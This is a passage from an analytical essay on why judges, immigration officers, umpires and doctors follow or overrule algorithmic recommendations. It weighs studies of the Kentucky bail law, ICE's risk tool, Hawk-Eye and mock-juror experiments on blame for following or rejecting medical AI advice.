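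Albright first compared changes in the treatment of low- and moderate-risk defendants with those for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose from 31% to about 46%, while the treatment of high-risk defendants barely changed. If judges had become more lenient for some other reason, such as crowded jails, high-risk defendants should have benefited too.

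She also compared defendants with 13 points, just below the cut-off, with those with 14, just above it. The two groups are about equally risky, but only those with 13 points received the recommendation. Judges had treated the groups differently even before the law, because 13 points counted as "moderate" risk and 14 as "high", and because defendants with 14 points more often had felony convictions. The gap in lenient decisions was 6.5 percentage points before the law and 12.7 afterwards, so the estimated effect of the recommendation is 6.2 percentage points. That is an increase of about 40% relative to the 16% of defendants with 14 points whom judges released without money bail.

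The law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had previously been optional, so some judges may have become more lenient because they were hearing it for the first time. To find out how many, Albright looked at the boundary between 5 and 6 points, where the label changes from low to moderate but the recommendation does not. The gap in lenient decisions there was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 afterwards, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% reduces the effect at the higher cut-off to between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points, or an increase of 30–40%.

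That range understates the uncertainty because it leaves out the imprecision in the earlier gaps, which are based on less than three months of data from before the law.

Albright's simpler check avoids most of the problem by looking at people charged with misdemeanours who had no points. A judge hardly needs a checklist to see that they are low risk. Before the law, judges released 66% of them without money bail, and the recommendation raised this by about 15 percentage points.

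### How far the judges gave way

Albright's figures also give a rough estimate of the deference rate. Without the recommendation, judges would have denied lenient bail to about 69% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. The recommendation lowered that share by 15 percentage points. Assuming it made no judge harsher, judges deferred to it in about 22% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. They still departed from it in more than half of the cases it covered.

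Judges also deferred unevenly, following the law most readily where they had the least reason to disagree with it. The same calculation implies a deference rate of about 44% for misdemeanour defendants with no points, but only 12% for defendants with 13 points.

These rates are far below the 77% to 90% that may apply to Spanish police, but they measure only the effect of adding the recommendation. Judges may already have been deferring to the risk levels, whereas a rate for the police would combine the effects of the rating and its official backing.

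Even so, this is about as close as the evidence comes to isolating compliance bias. The recommendation contained no new assessment of the defendant, yet judges chose the recommended option more often than they would have on the risk level alone. This may have improved their decisions if they had been requiring money from too many harmless people.

### Why the recommendation worked

One of the two theories Albright sets out is that a recommendation matters only because it helps a judge predict what a defendant will do. Kentucky's judges already had the risk level, so under this theory the law should have had no effect.

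In the other theory, a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a mistake. Because a crime by someone she released is visible and a needless detention is not, she has a reason to be harsh even when she thinks the risk is low. Once the legislature recommends release, she can share the blame for a bad outcome, so this theory predicts more lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants and no change for high-risk ones.

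In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a mistake is worse if the decision-maker went against advice, whereas in Albright's model, a mistake is easier to defend if the decision-maker followed advice. The difference matters when the recommendation is to release a defendant. A judge has little to fear from overruling that recommendation, but protection from blame for following it could have a large effect.

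The results rule out the simplest form of the prediction theory, but they don't establish that judges were avoiding blame. Albright's wording has become more cautious. In 2024, Albright suggested that recommendations gave judges "reputational cover", but a later abstract refers only to a change in the cost of certain decisions. At least three other explanations remain possible.

The recommendation may have given judges new information about risk. A judge who hears "moderate risk" does not learn how many such defendants miss court or commit crimes. If the legislature recommends releasing them, she may infer that few do. This explanation is less convincing for defendants with no criminal record and a minor charge, although judges had been refusing lenient bail to a third of them.

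Judges may also have felt obliged to carry out the legislature's policy, whether or not they feared blame. Albright cites New York judges who told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. She treats this as evidence that the law shielded them from blame, but a judge who was just obeying the law could have said the same thing. Any such obligation had limits in Kentucky, where judges still departed from the recommendation more often than not.

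The law also changed the default by making judges give a reason for requiring money from a low- or moderate-risk defendant. Giving a reason took only a few words, so this change seems unlikely to explain the whole effect. But the calls were short, and even a small obligation may have prompted some judges to reconsider.

Some independent evidence supports the idea that judges fear visible mistakes. Albright cites Angelova and colleagues' finding that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. Nothing about the next defendant had changed, but leniency may have felt more dangerous to the judge. The crime could also have made judges overestimate the risk defendants posed, so this evidence isn't conclusive either.

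### When the tool stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains people facing deportation, uses a tool that rates each person's danger to the public and risk of absconding. Until 5 June 2017, the tool could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE then removed the option of recommending release and made referrals much rarer, so the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

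In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared decisions shortly before and after the change. The share of people released, including those released on bond, fell from about 10% to about 5%. The tool now made many more detention recommendations, but officers departed from them only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's advice.

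ICE simultaneously changed how the tool calculated the risk of absconding, so Hausman cannot tell how much of the fall came from the recommendations. This makes his study a weaker test than Albright's of a recommendation's authority. It is more informative about decisions in a hierarchy, where a superior can reverse an officer's decision to overrule the tool. Some of the compliance in ICE's records may therefore come from supervisors rather than officers.

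Hausman also compares ICE officers with judges in criminal cases:

| Decision-makers | Recommendation | How often they overrode it |
|---|---|---:|
| ICE officers | Detain | Almost never |
| ICE officers, before June 2017 | Release | Well over half the time |
| Judges setting bail | Detain | Over half the time |
| Judges setting bail | Release | 12% |
| Judges considering an alternative to imprisonment | Use the alternative | 57% |
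| Judges considering an alternative to imprisonment | Do not use it | 27% |

The ICE officers treated the software's recommendations to detain and to release in opposite ways. Neither general trust in the tool nor a lack of time to check it can explain the difference, since either should have led officers to accept release recommendations too. Hausman suggests that the officers' lack of independence may explain why they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. But the law requires ICE to detain some people, so officers had no real choice in those cases.

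Records from New York show how hard it is to separate a tool's effect from the effect of the policy around it. In a court declaration supporting a lawsuit against ICE, Hausman (2020) examined people whom the tool rated low on both danger and flight risk. Officials released 40% of them before June 2017 and 3% afterwards.

The contrast overstates the effect of the software change, because releases had already become less common. Hausman's yearly figures imply that in 2017, before the change, officials released 31 of 155 such people (20%), although the tool recommended release for 148 of them, so officials were already rejecting most of its release recommendations. According to Defense One (2018), the government said it removed these recommendations to bring the process into line with an executive order on immigration enforcement. President Trump had signed that order in January 2017, so officials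 may have been responding to it before the software changed.

Officials also detained people when the tool did not recommend detention. In 2018 it referred 144 of 163 low-risk cases in New York to a supervisor and recommended detention in the other 19. Officials released five people. They may have needed a recommendation to protect them if they released someone, but the result fits equally well with supervisors knowing that the government wanted more detention.

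ICE's records also leave out cases in which officers did not use the tool. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* reports that a later government audit found officers had failed to complete an assessment for 33% of detained people. Officers could avoid the tool this way, and an override rate based on completed assessments would not include these cases. In the audit's sample, 71% of releases against the tool's recommendation lacked sufficient justification.

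### Mistakes in sentencing guidelines

Official recommendations influenced judges long before software generated any of them. Many US courts use sentencing guidelines, which recommend a punishment based on features of the crime and the offender. Judges often give sentences close to the recommended ones, but this doesn't show that the guidelines influence them. People in the courts may already agree with the legislature about what a crime deserves, as *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2012) points out.

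Bushway and colleagues used arithmetic mistakes to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the facts it is based on. Suppose two offenders have similar records and committed similar crimes, but an addition error on one worksheet makes the recommended sentence a year too long. The extra year reflects nothing about that offender, so if he receives a longer sentence than the other man, the recommendation is the likely cause.

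According to Albright's account of the study, recommendations that were too high or too low because of such mistakes affected sentences. This suggests that the guidelines influence judges' decisions rather than just matching views the judges had already reached. It doesn't show that judges knowingly followed advice they doubted, because a judge who didn't notice the mistake may have taken the figure as a fair measure of how serious the case was. The Kentucky judges knew both the risk level and where the recommendation came from, so they were less likely to misunderstand it in this way.

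### Umpires whose mistakes a machine could expose

If protection from blame matters, professionals should also change their decisions when an algorithm gives no advice but makes some mistakes more troublesome than others. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) tested this in men's professional tennis. From 2006, many tournaments let players challenge a call using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that works out where the ball landed, and a screen showed the result to the whole stadium. Officials saw nothing from Hawk-Eye before making a call, so it could not advise them.

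If officials call a ball in when it was out, Hawk-Eye's correction normally settles who won the point. If they call a ball out when it was in, they have wrongly stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too.

Almog and colleagues compared 109 matches from before players could challenge calls with 589 from afterwards. Before challenges, officials wrongly called "in" about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. This share rose by 8.6 percentage points once players could challenge. For balls up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. Officials showed no sign of having become less accurate overall, but they had shifted towards the mistake that was less likely to start an argument.

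Embarrassment at being corrected does not seem to explain the direction of this shift. Among balls within 100 mm of the line, players' challenges overturned 34% of wrong "in" calls but only 22% of wrong "out" calls. An official who mainly wanted to avoid a public correction should therefore have called more balls out, but the shift was toward calling fewer out. Officials seem to have been influenced more by what happened after a correction than by the embarrassment of being corrected.

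Corrections still affected officials' later calls within a match. After Hawk-Eye overturned a call, officials became less likely to make the same call ("in" or "out") on later close balls. The effect was stronger when they had wrongly stopped play.

Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random, which weakens the comparison. When Almog and colleagues looked only at events played under both systems, the shift was about 30% smaller and could have been due to chance. They also cite two 2026 studies that found similar adjustments by umpires in baseball, where players can now challenge ball and strike calls.

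The tennis finding supports the assumption behind Albright's second theory, that professionals consider how a mistake will affect them as well as how likely it is. It isn't evidence of compliance bias, because the officials were not following a recommendation.

### Whether an algorithm is needed

Official recommendations can change decisions, but none of these studies held a recommendation constant and varied who endorsed it. Kentucky's judges might have responded in much the same way to a recommendation printed by the checklist's designers. Albright's theory makes this unlikely, since a judge who pointed to a software designer would have less protection than one who pointed to a state law, but she can't test this with her data.

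The effect does not seem to depend on an algorithm either. If Kentucky's legislature had recommended lenient bail for anyone with fewer than two previous convictions, judges would have had the same protection. Sentencing guidelines affected judges even though the guidelines came from a worksheet that predicted nothing. Almog and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether tennis officials were responding to a machine or would have reacted the same way to any review. The Dutch experiments described earlier also suggest this, because participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's.

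Algorithms make it practical to check or guide more decisions. Hawk-Eye can check a call in seconds, and a risk tool can put a recommendation on every file. An agency can also change thousands of decisions by editing the software without publishing a new rule, as ICE did. Hausman argues that governments should make such changes as openly as any other policy change.

Official backing alone does not seem to produce near-total compliance. Kentucky's judges could cite a state law to justify following its recommendation, yet they rejected it in most cases. ICE officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, but they answered to supervisors who could reverse them and to a government that wanted more detention. Spanish police officers also work in a hierarchy, so their position is closer to the ICE officers' than to the judges'.

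## How following and overruling are judged, and what professionals say

A police officer who doubts a risk score may keep it because she expects more blame if she overrules it and someone gets hurt. That expectation is reasonable only if people blame professionals more for overruling advice than for following it. Researchers have tested whether they do by describing the same harm to different groups of people and varying whether the professional took the advice. Most of these experiments are about doctors.

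### Doctors who accept or reject an AI's dose

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave US adults one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital routinely used an approved AI system, which recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. Her doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with a higher rating meaning less risk of liability.

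Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with American and German adults in 2023, and with German physicians in 2023 and 2024. They included physicians because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide malpractice cases. The table shows the average ratings.

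| Who judged the doctor | Standard dose advised: accepted | Standard dose advised: rejected | Unusual dose advised: accepted | Unusual dose advised: rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,356 US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| 1,202 US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| 1,358 German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| 248 German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

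When the AI recommended standard care, every group judged the doctor more harshly for rejecting the advice than for accepting it. The gap was 1.90 points in 2020 and between 0.51 and 0.72 points in the three later groups. When the AI recommended unusual care, the gap was only 0.54 points in 2020, and the later groups showed no significant difference.

A doctor who rejects an AI's advice to give the standard dose departs from both the advice and normal practice. To separate the two effects, we can compare doctors who gave the same dose. In the 2020 experiment, doctors who followed the AI's advice scored 1.22 points higher than those who gave the same dose against its advice, for both the standard and the unusual dose. Giving the standard dose added another 0.68 points. A doctor who rejects unusual advice and gives the standard dose therefore loses the protection of following the AI but gains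 some from following normal practice.

Tobia and colleagues predicted that the legal incentive to follow AI would grow as its use became more common. But among US adults, the advantage of having followed the AI fell from 1.22 points in their 2020 study to 0.42 in a 2023 study by Tacconelli and colleagues. Tacconelli and colleagues used a different recruitment company and slightly different question wording, so public opinion may have changed less than the figures suggest.

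A lower rating also does not mean a jury would find the doctor negligent. In all three later groups, the average rating for rejecting standard advice was still above the midpoint of the scale. Participants read a short text and judged the case on their own, whereas real jurors hear competing experts and discuss the case together.

In every version, the hospital had already adopted the AI, so a doctor who rejected its advice was also going against a tool her employer endorsed. The experiments can't show whether people would blame her less for rejecting advice from an AI she had chosen herself.

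### Radiologists who miss what an AI found

The penalty for overruling also appears in judgments of radiologists. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* describes an experiment, led by Brown University researchers, in which 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist accused of malpractice and judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Participants were more likely to hold the radiologist responsible for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it. Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something an AI has found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

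The tendency weakened when participants learned how often the AI was wrong, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. Overruling an alarm looks more reasonable if many of the tool's alarms are false. A researcher quoted by the health-care publication AJMC (2026) suggests people may expect too much of AI, which would make contradicting it look worse than it should.

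People also consider how carefully the radiologist worked. In a follow-up study, mock jurors read about a patient who suffered irreversible brain damage after a radiologist missed an abnormality that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports 282 participants.

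In Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), one of the researchers argues that disagreeing with AI has become too risky for radiologists. But if a second reading reduces blame by more than 20 percentage points, a radiologist who doubts an alert can protect herself by checking again. Fear of blame would then make her do more work, and she would comply out of fear only if she lacked time for the second reading.

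Both studies are about missed abnormalities. A radiologist can also err by accepting a false alarm, which may cause needless tests but is less likely to result in a lawsuit over brain damage. The results are therefore better evidence about the danger of dismissing a warning than about the danger of overruling a tool in general.

### Consulting a tool and obeying it

People may think less of a professional for using a decision tool, even one who follows its advice. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2023), in *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids*, cite early studies in which people judged doctors who used diagnostic aids as less competent and professional than those who relied on their own judgment. In one such experiment, Shaffer and colleagues (2013) found that people rated a doctor who used a computer aid less favourably than one who made the diagnosis unaided. They did not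 give lower ratings to a doctor who consulted an expert colleague, so the objection was to the computer rather than to seeking help.

The loss of respect may depend on the stakes. *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust* reports that people had less trust in the competence and integrity of doctors who used decision software in a high-risk case, but that the software made no difference in a low-risk case.

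Nurek and Kostopoulou describe experiments by Pezzo and Pezzo on how people judge fictional doctors who use a decision aid. In one, psychology students considered a doctor who followed the aid less negligent for missing a diagnosis than a doctor who had no aid, but they also thought less of his decision when the diagnosis was right. They seem to have given the aid some of the blame for a failure and some of the credit for a success. In a second experiment, medical and non-medical students found a doctor more at fault for a fatal error if he had rejected the aid's advice than if he had followed it.

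These findings suggest why a professional might both avoid a tool and follow it. Using the tool may make her look less skilled before anything has gone wrong, but having followed it gives her some protection if something does. If the tool is optional, she can keep her reputation by not using it. Once her employer puts its output on every file, she can't hide that she uses it, but she can follow it to avoid being seen to overrule it.

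However, the evidence that using a tool harms a professional's reputation is mixed. Nurek and Kostopoulou also cite later research in which people appreciated professionals who used an aid to supplement their own judgment. In their experiment with 730 UK adults, only about 6% initially said that doctors should never use such programs.

Those participants imagined seeing a family doctor about stomach pain and constipation. A computer program approved by the National Health Service (NHS) recommended a test to rule out a serious disease, and the doctor either followed this advice or did not. When the test was noninvasive, following the advice raised satisfaction by about 31 points on a 100-point scale if the disease proved serious. It raised satisfaction by 17 points if the disease did not prove serious, even though a doctor who ignored the advice had missed nothing dangerous.

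But following the advice always meant ordering a test, so patients may have valued the test rather than the doctor's obedience. They were also more satisfied when the program recommended an invasive test than a non-invasive one, which suggests they wanted the doctor to be thorough. The experiment had no version in which the program advised against a test. In that case, patients might well prefer a doctor who overruled it.

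### Handing over an unpleasant decision

If people use algorithms to escape blame, they should be especially willing to let one make decisions that hurt somebody. Maasland and Weißmüller tested this in *Blame the Machine?* (2022) with 288 graduate students and young professionals in Germany. Participants imagined managing a company's software engineers and had to predict how well ten of them would perform. Some read that the company would promote the engineers predicted to perform best, and others that it would dismiss those predicted to perform worst. Participants could make the predictions themselves or leave all ten to an algorithm that was about as accurate as they were.

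Only 23% chose the algorithm. The share was 25% for dismissals and 21% for promotions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seeing the algorithm make practice forecasts had a much larger effect, reducing the share from 30% to 15%. People's aversion to an algorithm they had seen make mistakes was therefore stronger than any wish to use it to avoid blame.

The experiment is a weak test of fear of blame, because the engineers were fictional and nobody could hold participants responsible for a dismissal. At most, participants might have felt uncomfortable. They also chose in advance whether to hand over the whole task, whereas a manager who already has an algorithm's recommendation to dismiss someone would have to overrule it to keep that person on. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the findings on mock jurors, but it suggests that people seldom adopt an algorithm to avoid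 blame.

### What judges and doctors say

Interviews can show whether professionals think about blame when they use a tool. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large US criminal courts about the risk scores they see when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Several feared appearing in the news if someone they released went on to hurt a person. Judges in one county called this concern the local newspaper's "rule".

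The judges used the scores selectively. One admitted to citing a favourable score when he had decided not to lock up a defendant against the victim's wishes. In the hearings Esthappan observed, judges often opened by saying that a statistically validated assessment guided their decisions. When a score did not suit them, they said they were ruling "despite" it and gave a brief reason.

Esthappan concludes that judges take a political risk when they depart from a score to release someone, but not when they depart from it to be harsh. The extra-loss model predicts this imbalance. A judge who already wants to release a defendant can still use a low score as political cover, as judges in Kentucky may have done with the legislature's recommendation.

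Judges also overruled scores in both directions when they felt sure. One dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack cocaine, because the score reflected a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched her detain a man with a low score who had carried a gun with an extended magazine. Another judge said he went straight to the score when he had no time to read the whole file.

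A national survey by DeMichele and colleagues, cited by Esthappan, comes closer to showing judges following advice they doubt. In the survey, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with the risk scores, while 79% said they always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. So at least 16% often decided as the tool recommended without often agreeing with its scores. This shows that distrust and compliance can occur together in the same professionals, but it doesn't measure compliance bias, because some of these judges may have reached the same decisions for their own reasons.

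Some doctors expect blame whether they follow an AI's recommendation or overrule it. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, physicians worried about their legal position if they overruled the AI. But one psychiatrist said that if a colleague trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, the colleague would still be at fault. Mock jurors are more forgiving of doctors who follow advice than this psychiatrist expects. If many doctors share his view, fear of blame will make them less likely to comply, as it seems to have done among the experienced IT staff in India.

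Other physicians describe little deference. In *Nothing works without the doctor*, many of those who had tried a decision support system said they preferred to make their own assessment first and then use the recommendation to question it. When they could no longer follow the system's reasoning, they often went back to their own view. However, they were describing a test of the system, and people may be reluctant to admit that they simply followed a computer's recommendation.

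Deference could also come from respect for authority. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who has heard that the hospital's new AI diagnoses better than the average specialist. They suggest that overruling it may feel to her like overruling a senior colleague on the telephone, but they offer no interviews or data to support this. Their suggestion is plausible for a junior doctor who respects the tool, but it explains less about a professional who distrusts it.

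All these accounts show what professionals expect and how they justify themselves, which may differ from what causes their decisions. For example, a judge may sincerely cite public safety when she is actually worried about news coverage, or blame news coverage for a decision she would have made anyway. Esthappan acknowledges that the interviews do not systematically capture how judges' use of the scores affects who goes free.

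### Whether overruling brings real sanctions

There is little evidence that professionals suffer formal sanctions for overruling an algorithm. Tacconelli and colleagues used invented cases partly because there have been too few real negligence cases involving medical AI. *Augmentation or erosion*, citing an opinion article from September 2026, notes that the body that handles negligence claims against the NHS in England has received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor. The medical regulator has also received complaints about doctors who misused AI. Neither fact shows that anyone was penalised for rejecting an AI's advice, and the complaints may well concern doctors who relied on AI too much.

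In the case of the woman whose VioGén rating police had lowered, the Spanish court ruled against the Interior Ministry, so the judgment provides little evidence about what an individual officer risks.

Less formal obstacles to overriding are better documented. Supervisors reversed immigration officers' decisions to release people, and call workers in Allegheny County needed approval to override. Such obstacles can discourage overrides even if no one has ever been fired or lost a lawsuit over one.

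Professionals' fear of being punished for overruling a tool may be justified despite the lack of recorded sanctions. If they rarely dare to overrule it, there will be few harmful overrides to punish. Most malpractice claims also settle before they reach a jury, as Tobia and colleagues point out, though both sides negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

Comparing legal systems could help test how much lawsuits matter. Holm and colleagues explain that New Zealand compensates injured patients without requiring them to prove fault, and that these patients cannot sue for damages. If fear of lawsuits causes much of the compliance, doctors in New Zealand should overrule the same tool more often than American doctors do in similar cases. Doctors there might still worry about their reputation or professional discipline.

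### How much compliance the fear of blame could produce

Mock jurors judge cases in which harm has already occurred, but a doctor must also consider how likely her decision is to cause harm. Suppose half of jurors would blame her for harm after following advice, and three-quarters would blame her for the same harm after overruling it. She believes following the advice carries a 30% risk of harm and overruling it a 25% risk. Her risk of blame is then 15% if she follows the advice and about 19% if she overrules it. If she cares only about blame, she will follow the advice even though she believes overruling it would be safer for the patient.

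In this example, she would overrule the advice only if doing so reduced the risk of harm by more than a third. Under the simple assumptions used earlier to illustrate the extra-loss model, fear of blame would make her follow about a fifth of the recommendations she disagreed with.

A stronger reaction from jurors would have a limited effect on deference. If half of them already blame a doctor who follows bad advice, overruling can at most double her chance of being blamed, which would raise the deference rate to a third. For the rate to reach 55%, the lowest estimate for Spanish police, the consequences of being blamed would also have to be about 1.7 times as bad after overruling as after following. For it to reach 77%, they would have to be nearly four times as bad. Mock-juror studies can't rule out such a difference, because they measure whether people find fault, not whether a professional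 loses her career.

Professionals should also be safer overruling a tool when they have good grounds for distrusting it. Mock jurors who knew the AI's error rate were more lenient towards radiologists, so an officer who could show that a tool was often wrong would probably face less blame than one who only had a feeling. To show this, she would need her employer to publish the error rate, or her own record of the errors she had seen.

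Participants in these experiments did not judge police officers or caseworkers, and the penalty may be larger when a victim's death becomes national news. But the penalty is clearest for professionals who dismiss a warning, and a Spanish officer who raises a VioGén rating is making the warning stronger.
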